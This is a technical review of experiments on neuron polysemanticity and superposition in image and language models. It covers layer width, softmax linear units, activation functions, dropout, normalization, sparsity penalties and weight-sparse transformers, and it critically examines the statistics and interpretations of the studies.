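Under the superposition hypothesis, Cammarata expected such a severe shortage of neurons to force unrelated features into the same ones, but he found all ten neurons easy to interpret. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. Two others responded to circles and replaced a more elaborate set of circle detectors. 高 calls all 480 of the original neurons curve detectors, but 480 is the size of the whole block, which also contains neurons for boundaries and fur. How the other seven neurons divided up that work therefore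 matters as much as the three that 高 describes.

The account also doesn't give the narrowed network's accuracy. A large drop would suggest that the network lost many of the features the original block represented, which superposition theory allows because a network may give its least useful features no capacity. It would be much more surprising if the narrowed network had stayed nearly as accurate with ten clean neurons.

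### Coarse neurons and mixed neurons

Whether a neuron is called coarse (responding to many kinds of car) or polysemantic (responding to cats and cars) depends on someone's judgement of what belongs together. In the ten-neuron experiment, Cammarata made that judgement, and he ran the experiment to answer an objection to his own theory. The account of the experiment mentions no blinded raters.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on who judges it. Gorton considered the original mixed3b neuron for curves in two orientations a good candidate for superposition, while Cammarata considers the narrowed block's neuron for ten orientations a clean detector. These judgements may be compatible, because detecting curves at any angle is a simple rule, while detecting them at only two particular angles is an odd one. Artificial curves could test this. A neuron that detects curves in general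 should respond at every angle, while one that mixes separate orientations should respond strongly around each of them and only weakly in between.

Cammarata's wider theory makes relatedness harder to judge. He attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity that remains in modern networks to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends during training from what it already detects to something adjacent, then to something adjacent to that, and so on. In his example, a neuron starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, spreads to other yellow things, round things and dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually reaches broccoli. Each step seems natural, but enough steps could connect almost any two things, and most researchers would call a neuron for flowers, dogs and broccoli polysemantic.

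The theory is easier to test by watching the steps as they happen. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and reports that they expanded to respond to adjacent inputs. This is better evidence than an explanation made up afterward to connect a neuron's inputs, because the data fix the order of the steps. It still relies on his judgement of whether each new input is adjacent to the last, but other raters could judge this without knowing which sequences came from real neurons and which were shuffled.

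The ten-neuron result is hard to explain by chance. If a network assigned each feature at random to one of ten neurons, the probability that all ten curve detectors would end up in the same neuron is one in a billion. So if 高's description is accurate, something about the curve detectors, perhaps the earlier neurons they share as inputs, made them merge.

Superposition need not combine features arbitrarily, however. Features that share neurons interfere least if they rarely occur together, and a single point in an image seldom has curves at ten different angles. A better test for distinguishing coarse neurons from superposition is whether the network can still recover the separate features. If the narrowed block has only become coarser, its ten activations at a given point should be enough to detect a curve but not to predict its angle well. If it uses superposition, the angle should be recoverable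 from the ten activations together, even though no single neuron indicates it. Researchers could train a probe to predict the angle and then check whether later neurons use the same information. The probe would have to use activations from only one position, because a map of where a curve detector fires traces the curve's outline, which shows its angle.

Another test would be to retrain the network from different random weights. In Cammarata's description of superposition, a network could pack its features in many almost equally good ways, so the combinations should vary between runs, whereas similar groups should reappear if neurons merge related things. Superposition would be supported if, for instance, neurons in a narrowed block combined a curve with a patch of fur in one run and with a color in the next, while later layers still responded to each separately.

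Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap, apply criteria to language models that depend less on whether inputs look alike. But judging a neuron by its output, as Shone and Dunlap do, would be too lenient for InceptionV1. A ReLU neuron affects the next layer through the same outgoing weights whether a curve or a patch of fur has activated it, so even a neuron that responds to an arbitrary mixture of inputs could appear to have a single function.

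### Which theoretical predictions survive

The results best fit the simplest prediction, that widening a layer lets more features have their own neuron when the set of features is fixed. In the toy network, this holds up to one neuron per feature. The plateau in AlexNet also fits if scene recognition, unlike predicting text, needs only a limited number of concepts.

The toy network also supports the prediction that polysemantic neurons can exist without a shortage of neurons, but it does not support chance collisions as the cause. The polysemantic neurons that remained in the cleanest networks fired for most features, while a collision usually involves two. Their number also changed with the length of the input, which does not appear in the collision formula. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons for 512 features and 1,024 neurons, and 65 remained, but this match appears to be a coincidence.

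The most doubtful claim is that a shortage of neurons makes a network combine unrelated features. Jermyn and colleagues found highly polysemantic neurons in narrow networks, but their 512 features were independent and unrelated, so any mixture was bound to look arbitrary. Photographs contain many related features, and InceptionV1 seems to have merged some of these. The theory may therefore hold for independent features but predict the wrong kind of neuron for natural data. To rule out arbitrary mixtures, the InceptionV1 result would need blinded ratings and a repeat in a later layer. The later layer matters because curves are common in photographs, and the toy models predict the most mixing when features are rare.

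None of these experiments shows how width would affect polysemanticity in a transformer. Narrowing mixed3b created a bottleneck in InceptionV1, but information in a transformer can bypass an MLP block through the residual stream. Narrowing the block therefore limits what that layer can compute, but not what information later layers can receive from earlier ones. Linsefors, who expects no superposition among MLP neurons, could therefore accept the InceptionV1 result without expecting width to have the same effect in a language model.

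Comparing released transformers cannot replace retraining, because they may differ in more than width. In one pair of Granite mixture-of-experts models, for example, inneratom-ai found that the larger needed more neurons per token mostly because it had more layers. A direct test would be to train versions of GPT-2 small on the same text with 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 neurons per MLP block, keeping its 12 layers and 768-dimensional residual stream. The two wider versions would have about 181 and 294 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

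If transformers, like the toy network, have a group of polysemantic neurons with about as many members as the vector they read from has dimensions, that group would make up a quarter of the neurons in the narrowest version, an eighth in the next and a sixteenth in the widest. In ordinary model families, the residual stream and the MLP blocks usually grow together, so the group would remain a quarter of the neurons at every size, and a comparison of small and large models would show no effect of width.

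## Experiments with the activation function: softmax linear units

Instead of adding neurons, researchers can try to reduce polysemanticity by changing the activation function, the nonlinearity that turns a neuron's input into its activation. The best-known attempt is the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which Elhage and colleagues tested in 2022 on language models with up to 50 billion parameters. In models of up to 40 layers, people could interpret about 60 percent of the neurons with SoLU, compared with 35 percent without it, and the models performed equally well. But the researchers found signs that many mixed features had survived in weak activations that the raters did not see.

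### How SoLU favors features with their own neuron

GELU multiplies each neuron's input *x* by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on *x*, approximately sigmoid(1.7x). SoLU uses a softmax instead, so the factor also depends on the other neurons in the layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the input to neuron *i*, and the sum runs over the whole layer. The factors add up to 1, so one neuron's factor can be large only if the others are small. With inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), the factor is 0.476 for each input of 4 and 0.024 for each input of 1, which gives activations of about (1.9, 0.024, 1.9, 0.024). A 4-fold difference in input becomes an approximately 80-fold difference in activation.

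This competition penalizes features spread over several neurons. Each feature in the table produces an input vector of length 4 in a layer of four neurons.

| Inputs | Activations after SoLU | Length after SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | 3.8 |
| (2.8, 2.8, 0, 0) | (1.3, 1.3, 0, 0) | 1.9 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 |

GELU would leave all three lengths close to 4. With SoLU, a feature on a single neuron keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread over four neurons loses three quarters of it. Training should therefore tend to give important features their own neurons.

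Real layers have thousands of neurons, so the softmax suppresses each one much more. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, a neuron with an input of 4 has an activation of only 0.07 if all the other inputs are zero. It needs an input of about 8 to reach a softmax value of 0.5.

### The performance cost and the extra LayerNorm

SoLU alone made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts this drop, because a network that can no longer share neurons between features has to leave some features out.

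Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after SoLU, which subtracts the layer's mean activation from each neuron's activation and divides the result by the standard deviation across neurons. This eliminated the loss in performance. At every size, the new SoLU models matched ordinary ones with between 0.95 and 1.05 times as many parameters, and training took less than 1 percent longer. They seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, but showed no consistent difference across tasks.

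The researchers added LayerNorm because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. They later concluded that at least part of the improvement probably came from LayerNorm allowing superposition again.

### How LayerNorm restores spread-out features

Suppose one feature produces the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and another produces (1, 1, 0, 0). After SoLU, they become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so the first vector is about seven times as long as the second. The first has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 1.64, so LayerNorm turns it into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). The second has a mean and standard deviation of 0.18, so it becomes (1, 1, −1, −1). Both vectors now have a length of 2, so the spread-out feature is as strong as the concentrated one.

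This happens because LayerNorm gives the same output if every activation is multiplied by the same number. The denominator of the softmax is the same for all neurons on a given token, so it cancels out:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · e^x)

The softmax therefore does not affect what the model computes. One could train the same model with x · e^x, which involves no competition between neurons, and switch to SoLU afterward. The softmax changes only the activations before LayerNorm, but those are the activations the researchers interpreted.

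SoLU followed by LayerNorm still favors concentrated features when several features are present. If both features in the example occur together, the inputs are (5, 1, 0, 0) and the activations after SoLU are about (4.8, 0.02, 0, 0). After LayerNorm, the second neuron's output is only 0.008 higher than that of the two neurons with zero input, compared with 2 higher when the spread-out feature occurs alone. Elhage and colleagues proposed that their models therefore have two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the others have a large effect only when no such feature is active.

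The first neuron in the example responds to both features. Before LayerNorm, its activation is 3.8 for the first feature and 0.37 for the second, about a tenth as much, so a list of its strongest activations would show only the first feature. After LayerNorm, the activations are 1.73 and 1, so later layers receive more than half as much activation for the second feature as for the first.

To check whether this happens in real models, the researchers compared examples from the full range of activations before and after LayerNorm. Neurons that had seemed interpretable had many more unrelated examples after LayerNorm, mostly among the weak activations. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially when they describe body parts, and found the same pattern. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the researchers believed the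 difference was real because it was so large.

"Softmax Linear Units" describes the recovery in performance with LayerNorm as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition. The recovery is suggestive, but LayerNorm may also have helped by correcting the scale of the activations, which was the original reason for adding it. The "left" and "right" neuron shows that unrelated signals reach later layers, but it doesn't show that those layers use them. A more direct test would be to set the weak activations to zero after LayerNorm and measure the loss.

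A study of image models shows how hard it is to infer superposition from performance. In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) added SoLU and LayerNorm to several small networks. Accuracy fell by nearly 50 percent in networks modeled on MobileNet and hardly at all in those modeled on ConvNeXt. They concluded that the MobileNet-style networks rely on interference between features. But when they replaced those networks' batch normalization with LayerNorm, the loss shrank to 17 percent. Much of the original loss may therefore have come from combining SoLU with an unsuitable kind of normalization. The researchers also did not rate any neurons for interpretability, and LayerNorm can reintroduce superposition.

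### The rating study

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. In each pair, one model used SoLU with the extra LayerNorm and the other was an ordinary transformer. They drew 60 neurons at random from each model, 600 in all.

The raters were some of the paper's authors, who did not know which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 excerpts that made it fire strongly and spent one to two minutes looking for a rule. They called the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or phrases about music, explained at least 80 percent of the strongest firings. A neuron with 16 excerpts about music and four about tax law would therefore pass.

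In the models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 percent of ordinary neurons and 60 percent of SoLU neurons passed. At 64 layers, the shares were 33 and 42 percent. The researchers also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, and its share was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models.

With 60 neurons per model, a share *p* has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/60), or about 6 percentage points for both 35 and 60 percent. The difference between two models has a standard error of about 9 points. Pooling the four smaller sizes gives 240 neurons of each kind and reduces the standard error of the difference to 4.4 points, so the 25-point gap is far too large to be chance.

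The result at 64 layers is much less clear. The shares correspond to 20 and 25 neurons out of 60, a difference of only about one standard error. The data are compatible both with no benefit from SoLU at this size and with a benefit of 25 points, which is less than two standard errors above the observed 9. The fall in the SoLU share from 60 to 42 percent is about 2.5 standard errors, which is somewhat better evidence of a change.

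The LayerNorm control is also hard to interpret because its share, about 47 percent, is within 1.5 standard errors of the shares for both the ordinary model and the SoLU model. LayerNorm alone could account for none of the improvement or all of it.

The roughly flat share in ordinary transformers is also uncertain, because the study was too small to rule out a moderate trend with model size. If the share changed by the same amount from each size to the next, the standard error of the total change would be about 8 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a rise or fall of around 15 points between the smallest and largest models.

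Differences between raters add further uncertainty. One rater accepted about 20 percent of ordinary neurons and the other two about 40 percent, but all three accepted about 60 percent of SoLU neurons. The stricter rater was less willing to ignore weak activations, so SoLU may have looked better to this rater partly because it makes those activations smaller.

Some interpretations of individual neurons had better support than a list of examples. In a one-layer model, each neuron directly affects the prediction, so its weights show which tokens it promotes. One SoLU neuron fired on text in base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. As expected, the neuron made fragments of mixed upper- and lower-case letters more likely and common English words less likely.

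### Why SoLU may have helped less at 64 layers

Elhage and colleagues suggested that neurons in larger models might represent more sophisticated concepts, which people are less likely to recognize in one to two minutes. They had the impression that neurons in the 64-layer model did. But if this were the whole explanation, neurons in the ordinary 64-layer model should also have been harder to interpret, yet about the same share of them were interpretable as in smaller models.

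Neuron splitting would not necessarily make neurons less interpretable. In one case, a neuron that responded to hexadecimal numbers split into several that responded to particular hexadecimal characters, but "the character 3 in a hexadecimal number" is still a simple rule.

The researchers also suggested that depth or training dynamics might weaken SoLU's effect. Unlike the smaller models, the larger ones applied SoLU and LayerNorm separately to groups of neurons so that different processors could handle each group. As a result, a strongly active neuron in one group could not suppress a feature spread across neurons in another. But informal experiments suggested that the grouping made little difference to performance or interpretability.

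### The later caveat and the turn to sparse autoencoders

After publication, Elhage and colleagues warned that their measure, which uses a neuron's strongest activations, shows only whether the neuron is monosemantic when it fires strongly. They had hoped that neurons that met this standard would usually be monosemantic in general, but later experiments made them doubt this, especially for networks designed to have clean strong activations. They came to consider the measure a poor guide for experiments with architecture.

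This is a bigger problem when comparing SoLU models with ordinary ones than when comparing ordinary models of different sizes. SoLU shrinks the activations that raters would need to see to notice a second feature. Ordinary models don't, so the main reasons to doubt their flat trend are the small sample and the usual weaknesses of top examples.

Bricken and colleagues had expected that a monosemantic model might perform badly but would still be useful for research. But neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time, so the team concluded that the architectural approach was "non-viable" for language models. The loss function itself can favor polysemantic neurons.

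In Bricken and colleagues' example with four equally common features, a neuron that fires for both A and B gives a lower cross-entropy loss than one that fires for A alone. They noted that networks trained on squared error do not necessarily have this problem, and the same example shows why.

Suppose the model must output a 1 for the correct token and a 0 for the other three. If the neuron fires only for A, the error is zero when A occurs. Otherwise, the best output is ⅓ for each of the other tokens, with a squared error of (⅔)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)² = ⅔. The average squared error is ¾ × ⅔ = ½. If the neuron fires for A and B, the best output is always ½ for each of two tokens, so the average squared error is also (½)² + (½)² = ½. If errors on A's output count double, the average stays at ½ for the monosemantic neuron but rises to ⅝ for the polysemantic one.

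Bricken and colleagues therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reduce squared error. This training objective does not encourage combining features in the same way. They also examined the autoencoder's features across their full range of activations instead of only the strongest ones.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, draws a different lesson from SoLU. It suggests that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition in place, so the constraint should cover the whole network. SoLU did not catch on, and *Understanding Large Language Models* describes SoLU models as uncommon.

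### Other activation functions in a small network

If the loss function was the main obstacle, activation functions might have a clearer effect in networks trained on squared error. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) compared ReLU, GELU and two gated functions, SwiGLU and ReGLU, in networks with one layer of 4,096 neurons. ReGLU differs from SwiGLU only in that its gate uses ReLU.

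The data consisted of 25 or 50 clusters of points. The network had to predict a number that depended on one or three directions in the input, with different directions for each cluster. A neuron could therefore specialize in one cluster, and the researchers could check whether it had because they had created the clusters.

A neuron counted as specialized if its input weights pointed almost entirely along the directions relevant to one cluster. A specialized neuron counted as monosemantic if more than half of its squared activation came from that cluster. Multiplying the share of active neurons that were specialized by the share of specialized neurons that were monosemantic gives the proportion of all active neurons that passed both tests.

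| Activation function | 25 clusters, one direction each | 50 clusters, one direction each | 50 clusters, three directions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10% | 22% | 24% |
| GELU | 36% | 49% | 56% |
| ReGLU | 42% | 75% | 95% |
| SwiGLU | 41% | 27% | 36% |

ReGLU had the highest share each time, but ReLU had the largest number of such neurons. With 50 clusters and one direction each, the ReLU network had 3,332 active neurons, and about 740 passed both tests. The ReGLU network had only 399 active neurons, and about 300 passed. Comparisons of activation functions can therefore depend on whether researchers report shares or counts, as comparisons of model sizes do.

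Specialized neurons were also more likely to be monosemantic with ReLU and ReGLU than with their smoother counterparts, GELU and SwiGLU, possibly because ReLU cuts off weak signals while the smoother functions let some through.

The test for monosemanticity was lenient. A neuron with an activation of 3 on its own cluster and 1 on each of eight others would pass, because its own cluster accounts for 9/17 of the squared activation. The networks also had many more neurons than clusters, so little superposition was needed. The results show that the activation function can greatly change the share of monosemantic neurons, but they don't show that ReGLU would have the same advantage in a language model.

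### Gated and bilinear neurons

Gating had the opposite effect in an experiment with small transformers. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer models to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks often solve this task with waves, in which a neuron's activation rises and falls a fixed number of times as the remainder goes from 0 to 112. A neuron that follows one wave is easier to interpret than one that combines several.

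On average, a neuron's strongest wave accounted for 34% of the variation in its activation in ordinary MLP blocks and 17% in gated ones, although both kinds of model were almost perfectly accurate. The gated models still had the wave structure, but it appeared in combinations of neurons instead of single neurons.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The averages varied across the five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.12, so the difference is only about two standard errors. The gated blocks also had fewer neurons, 340 instead of 512, to match parameter counts, because a gated neuron has more weights.

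The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. SwiGLU was not consistently better than GELU on the clustered data either, and different solutions work well on the two tasks. Each point in the clustered data belongs to one cluster, so a gate can switch a neuron on for that cluster alone. In modular addition, every input requires the same few waves, so there is no particular group of inputs for a neuron to specialize in.

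Bilinear MLPs remove the nonlinearity from the gate, so a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) reports that these layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU. However, their neurons may not be the right units to interpret. Suppose one pair of neurons computes x₁² and x₂², and another pair computes (x₁ + x₂)²/2 and (x₁ − x₂)²/2. Each neuron in the first pair responds to one input and each in the second responds to both, but both pairs sum to x₁² + x₂². If the next layer uses only that sum, the monosemantic pair gives the network no advantage.

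Pearce and colleagues therefore interpreted the weights without relying on individual neurons. They chose an output, such as the digit 5 in an image classifier, and combined the weights of all the neurons that contribute to it into one matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix are input patterns, and the output is a weighted sum of the squared matches with these patterns:

output = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

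For the digit 5, the most important patterns matched its horizontal top stroke and its lower part. A handful of patterns per digit preserved nearly all of the classifier's accuracy, and similar patterns appeared in separate training runs. These results show that a layer can have interpretable structure whether or not its neurons are monosemantic.

### Keeping only the strongest units

A more direct form of competition is to keep the *k* largest activations and set the rest to zero. A later LayerNorm can undo the effect of SoLU's softmax, but it cannot recover activations that were set to zero.

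In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to the output of every layer except the last two, keeping 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 values. These values are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, but the rule gives them a privileged basis. In the early layers of an ordinary model, a unit's activation was about as spread out as if divided evenly among 12,000 tokens. With the rule, this fell to between 400 and 1,100 tokens. Increasing a single unit's activation could also steer the model's text toward a topic such as work or science.

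Some of this narrowing is automatic, because units that are usually zero respond to fewer tokens. Units in the wider model responded to fewer tokens, but width was not the only difference between the models. Both kept 64 values, so the wider model kept 3 percent of its units, while the narrower one kept 6 percent.

Performance also fell substantially. In the largest model, perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, rose from 9.3 to 11.6. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 64 to 33 percent, not far above guessing. Takahashi and colleagues describe the performance as competitive, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

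Competition can improve performance if the network has many more neurons to choose from. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced the MLP blocks of language models with large pools of neurons. For each token, a separate gating network selects eight neurons from each pool, and in the largest models each token uses less than 0.1 percent of the weights in these layers. At equal training compute, these models had lower perplexity than ordinary transformers. The selected neurons have no nonlinearity of their own, and adding ReLU, GELU or Swish to them raised perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1.

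Schug then examined which neurons a small model selected together when processing children's stories. The model used similar groups of neurons for different characters' names, and the group for "dog" resembled those for other animals. Schug interpreted groups rather than individual neurons, so each neuron could still belong to several unrelated groups.

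## Experiments with dropout, normalization, sparsity penalties and architecture

Training methods and architecture can change how selective neurons are even when each layer keeps the same width and activation function. In image classifiers, batch normalization made channels less selective for single classes, and a penalty on class selectivity cut it by more than half without reducing accuracy. The largest reported effect comes from Cammarata, who modified InceptionV1's architecture without changing its size or training data and reports that the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100 percent.

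### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step, so the network cannot rely on any single unit. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a network can compensate by copying a feature across several units. If each unit has a one-half chance of being off, a feature carried by one unit is missing half the time, while a feature copied across three units is missing only one time in eight. They expected networks to make just enough copies to withstand the dropout rate used in training.

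In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to classify handwritten digits with 10, 20 or 30 percent dropout, then removed more and more units. Accuracy on the training images barely fell until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on the true labels. The experiment shows how much a network relies on its units, but not how selective those units are.

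Copies also use up units. If a layer of 256 units has four copies of each feature, only 64 features can have their own units, so dropout could make a layer behave like a narrower one.

Dropout helped or harmed selectivity in AlexNet depending on which layer it was applied to. Bau and colleagues removed dropout from the fully connected layers of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. Accuracy fell from 50.0 to 49.2 percent, and the last convolutional layer developed more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) instead added dropout to the last convolutional layer, switching off half its channels at each step. Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points, and far fewer of the layer's channels matched a labelled concept.

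The two results are consistent if dropout makes units less specialized in the layer where it acts and more specialized in the layer before. Zhou and colleagues found direct evidence of this by removing channels one at a time and measuring how much accuracy fell for the most affected class. Adding dropout to the fifth convolutional layer made this fall in accuracy much smaller for channels in that layer but larger for channels in the fourth. In the other study, dropout acted on the fully connected layers, and the convolutional layer just before them had more object detectors. Both comparisons seem to use only one network per setting, so the pattern needs confirmation.

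### Batch normalization

During training, batch normalization takes each channel separately, subtracts its average over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. It usually comes just before the ReLU, and it makes deep networks easier to train.

When Bau and colleagues added batch normalization to every convolutional layer of AlexNet, accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 percent, but the number of concept detectors fell significantly. Their repeat training runs gave similar results, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Morcos and colleagues compared 11-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, four with batch normalization and four without. Many channels in the networks without it had high class selectivity. In the networks with it, selectivity was substantially lower, but the mutual information between a channel's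 activation and the image's class was higher.

Both studies therefore found that batch normalization makes single channels less selective, but its learned shift alone could produce the result on CIFAR-10. Suppose a channel's average input to the ReLU is 3 for dogs, −1 for birds and −2 for ships, with little variation within each class. The ReLU outputs 3, 0 and 0, so the class selectivity index is 1. If batch normalization adds 3 to each input, the channel still detects the same feature in the image, but the outputs become 6, 2 and 1, and the index falls to (6 − 1.5) / (6 + 1.5) = 0.6. Mutual information rises because the activation now also distinguishes birds from ships.

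A constant shift in activations cannot explain the loss of concept detectors in AlexNet. Bau and colleagues looked only at the positions of a channel's highest activations, and adding a constant to every activation does not change those positions. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of removing single channels, which also does not depend on the index. In all the convolutional layers they compared, removing a channel harmed the worst-affected class less in the AlexNet trained with batch normalization than in the one trained without it.

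Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalization "whitens" a layer's activations and so lets the network rotate its features away from individual channels during training. They also showed that random rotation destroys most of the matches between channels and concepts. Differences in scale between features may favor keeping them in separate channels, and batch normalization could weaken this effect by putting all channels on the same scale.

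This can only be part of the explanation. Batch normalization does not remove correlations between channels, as full whitening would. The ReLU still acts on each channel separately, so the basis remains privileged. The researchers offered the idea as an intuition and did not test it. Batch normalization also does not always prevent readable channels from forming. ResNet-152 uses it and still ranked first in the study's comparison of architectures, though its width may have helped.

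Normalization can also affect polysemanticity in ways unrelated to rotation. The LayerNorm that Elhage and colleagues added to SoLU probably let mixed features back in by amplifying weak activations.

### Raising and lowering class selectivity directly

Dropout and batch normalization change many things about training at once, so neither shows whether a network needs selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, controlled selectivity directly by adding a term to the loss:

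loss = cross-entropy − α · S

Here S is the class selectivity index, averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalizes it. The researchers left out the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective, and trained 20 networks for each value of α. The table shows the results of penalizing selectivity.

| Network and images | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in accuracy |
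|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times (0.35 to 0.22) | +2.0 points (51.6% to 53.6%) |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times (0.35 to 0.12) | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | About −1 point |

By contrast, rewarding selectivity significantly reduced ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest reward, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25 percent. At α = 0.7, when accuracy had already suffered, most units were still active on at least 80 percent of images, so the higher selectivity scores did not come simply from silenced units. Applying the reward to only the first or last three layers gave similar results.

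A network could lower the index without losing any information about classes, either by spreading that information over combinations of units or by adding a constant to every activation. For example, a unit with mean responses of 6 and 2 scores 0.5, but adding 10 to both lowers the score to 0.14, and the next layer can subtract the constant.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only rotated or shifted the networks' representations, using a similarity measure that ignores rotations and constant shifts. If it had, a penalized network should have resembled an ordinary one as closely as it resembled another penalized one. But penalized networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, at every penalty strength except the weakest in ResNet18. Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the combination of units with the highest class selectivity. Its selectivity fell as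 the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed, so the network may have kept much of its class information near the output in combinations of units.

Image classifiers trained under a penalty can therefore do without most of the class selectivity they normally learn, but ordinary networks still rely on their selective units. Zhou and colleagues removed a channel that responds to beds from a scene-recognition AlexNet. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. For more than half the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing random directions did less damage, so the effect is specific to channels.

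The experiments provide less evidence about monosemantic neurons than about class-selective ones. A clean curve detector scores near 0 on the class selectivity index, so the penalty would have little effect on it, while a reward for class selectivity would push it to favor one class. The drop in accuracy may partly come from forcing useful general features to become class detectors. To show that networks can do without monosemantic neurons, researchers would need to penalize selectivity for features, which requires knowing what the features are.

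### Penalties on activations

An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute activations to the loss, and it can be computed without a list of classes or features. It favors features that use few neurons. If a feature's activation vector has length 1 and lies on one neuron, the penalty is 1. If the same length is spread evenly over four neurons, each has an activation of 0.5 and the penalty is 2.

But the penalty does not stop different features from using the same neuron. Two features that never occur together add 1 to the penalty each time one of them appears, whether they share a neuron or have separate ones. The penalty therefore concentrates each feature on one neuron even if another feature is already there, which is how chance collisions arise. It can reduce the number of features spread over many neurons and still leave some neurons with two unrelated features.

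This helps explain why sparse activations went with clean neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' toy network but not in Bricken and colleagues' experiments.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Limiting connections instead of activations favors giving each feature its own neuron when neurons are plentiful. In the earlier scheme, four neurons store six features, and each feature activates two neurons. Each feature needs two connections to write to its neurons and two to read from them, or 24 in all. With six neurons, one for each feature, 12 connections are enough.

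Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied this idea at OpenAI to GPT-2-style models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense models and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited activations mildly, allowing one in four to be nonzero.

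To test whether these models were easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything else fixed at its average activation. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. They measured the size of each resulting circuit by counting its connections. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same loss on ordinary code.

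The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP block detects quotation marks of either kind. A second neuron is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The circuit's neurons and attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so it may be possible to understand them without looking at a particular task. A circuit for counting nested brackets was less isolated, with 283 connections for six channels.

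The number of connections partly reflects the training constraint. Ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 connections in a dense model but might have only 20 in a sparse one, even if the neurons and channels are the same. A 16-fold reduction in connections therefore does not mean there are 16 times fewer neurons to understand. It also doesn't mean that each neuron has a single function, because a neuron in one small circuit may belong to another too. Gao and colleagues found that some units in their circuits were monosemantic across all the training data, but others were not. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions, though less than in dense models.

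*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the weights remaining in these sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. A larger model improves this trade-off. When Gao and colleagues widened their models without adding layers or nonzero weights, loss fell and circuits shrank.

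This is one of the few experiments that change width in a transformer while holding depth fixed, but it does not isolate the effect of the number of neurons. If 10 million weights connect 10,000 neurons, each neuron has 1,000 connections on average, and spreading the same 10 million weights over 40,000 neurons reduces that to 250. Wider layers may therefore have helped because there were more neurons or because each neuron had fewer connections. An ordinary dense model gains connections per neuron as it widens, so it may not benefit similarly.

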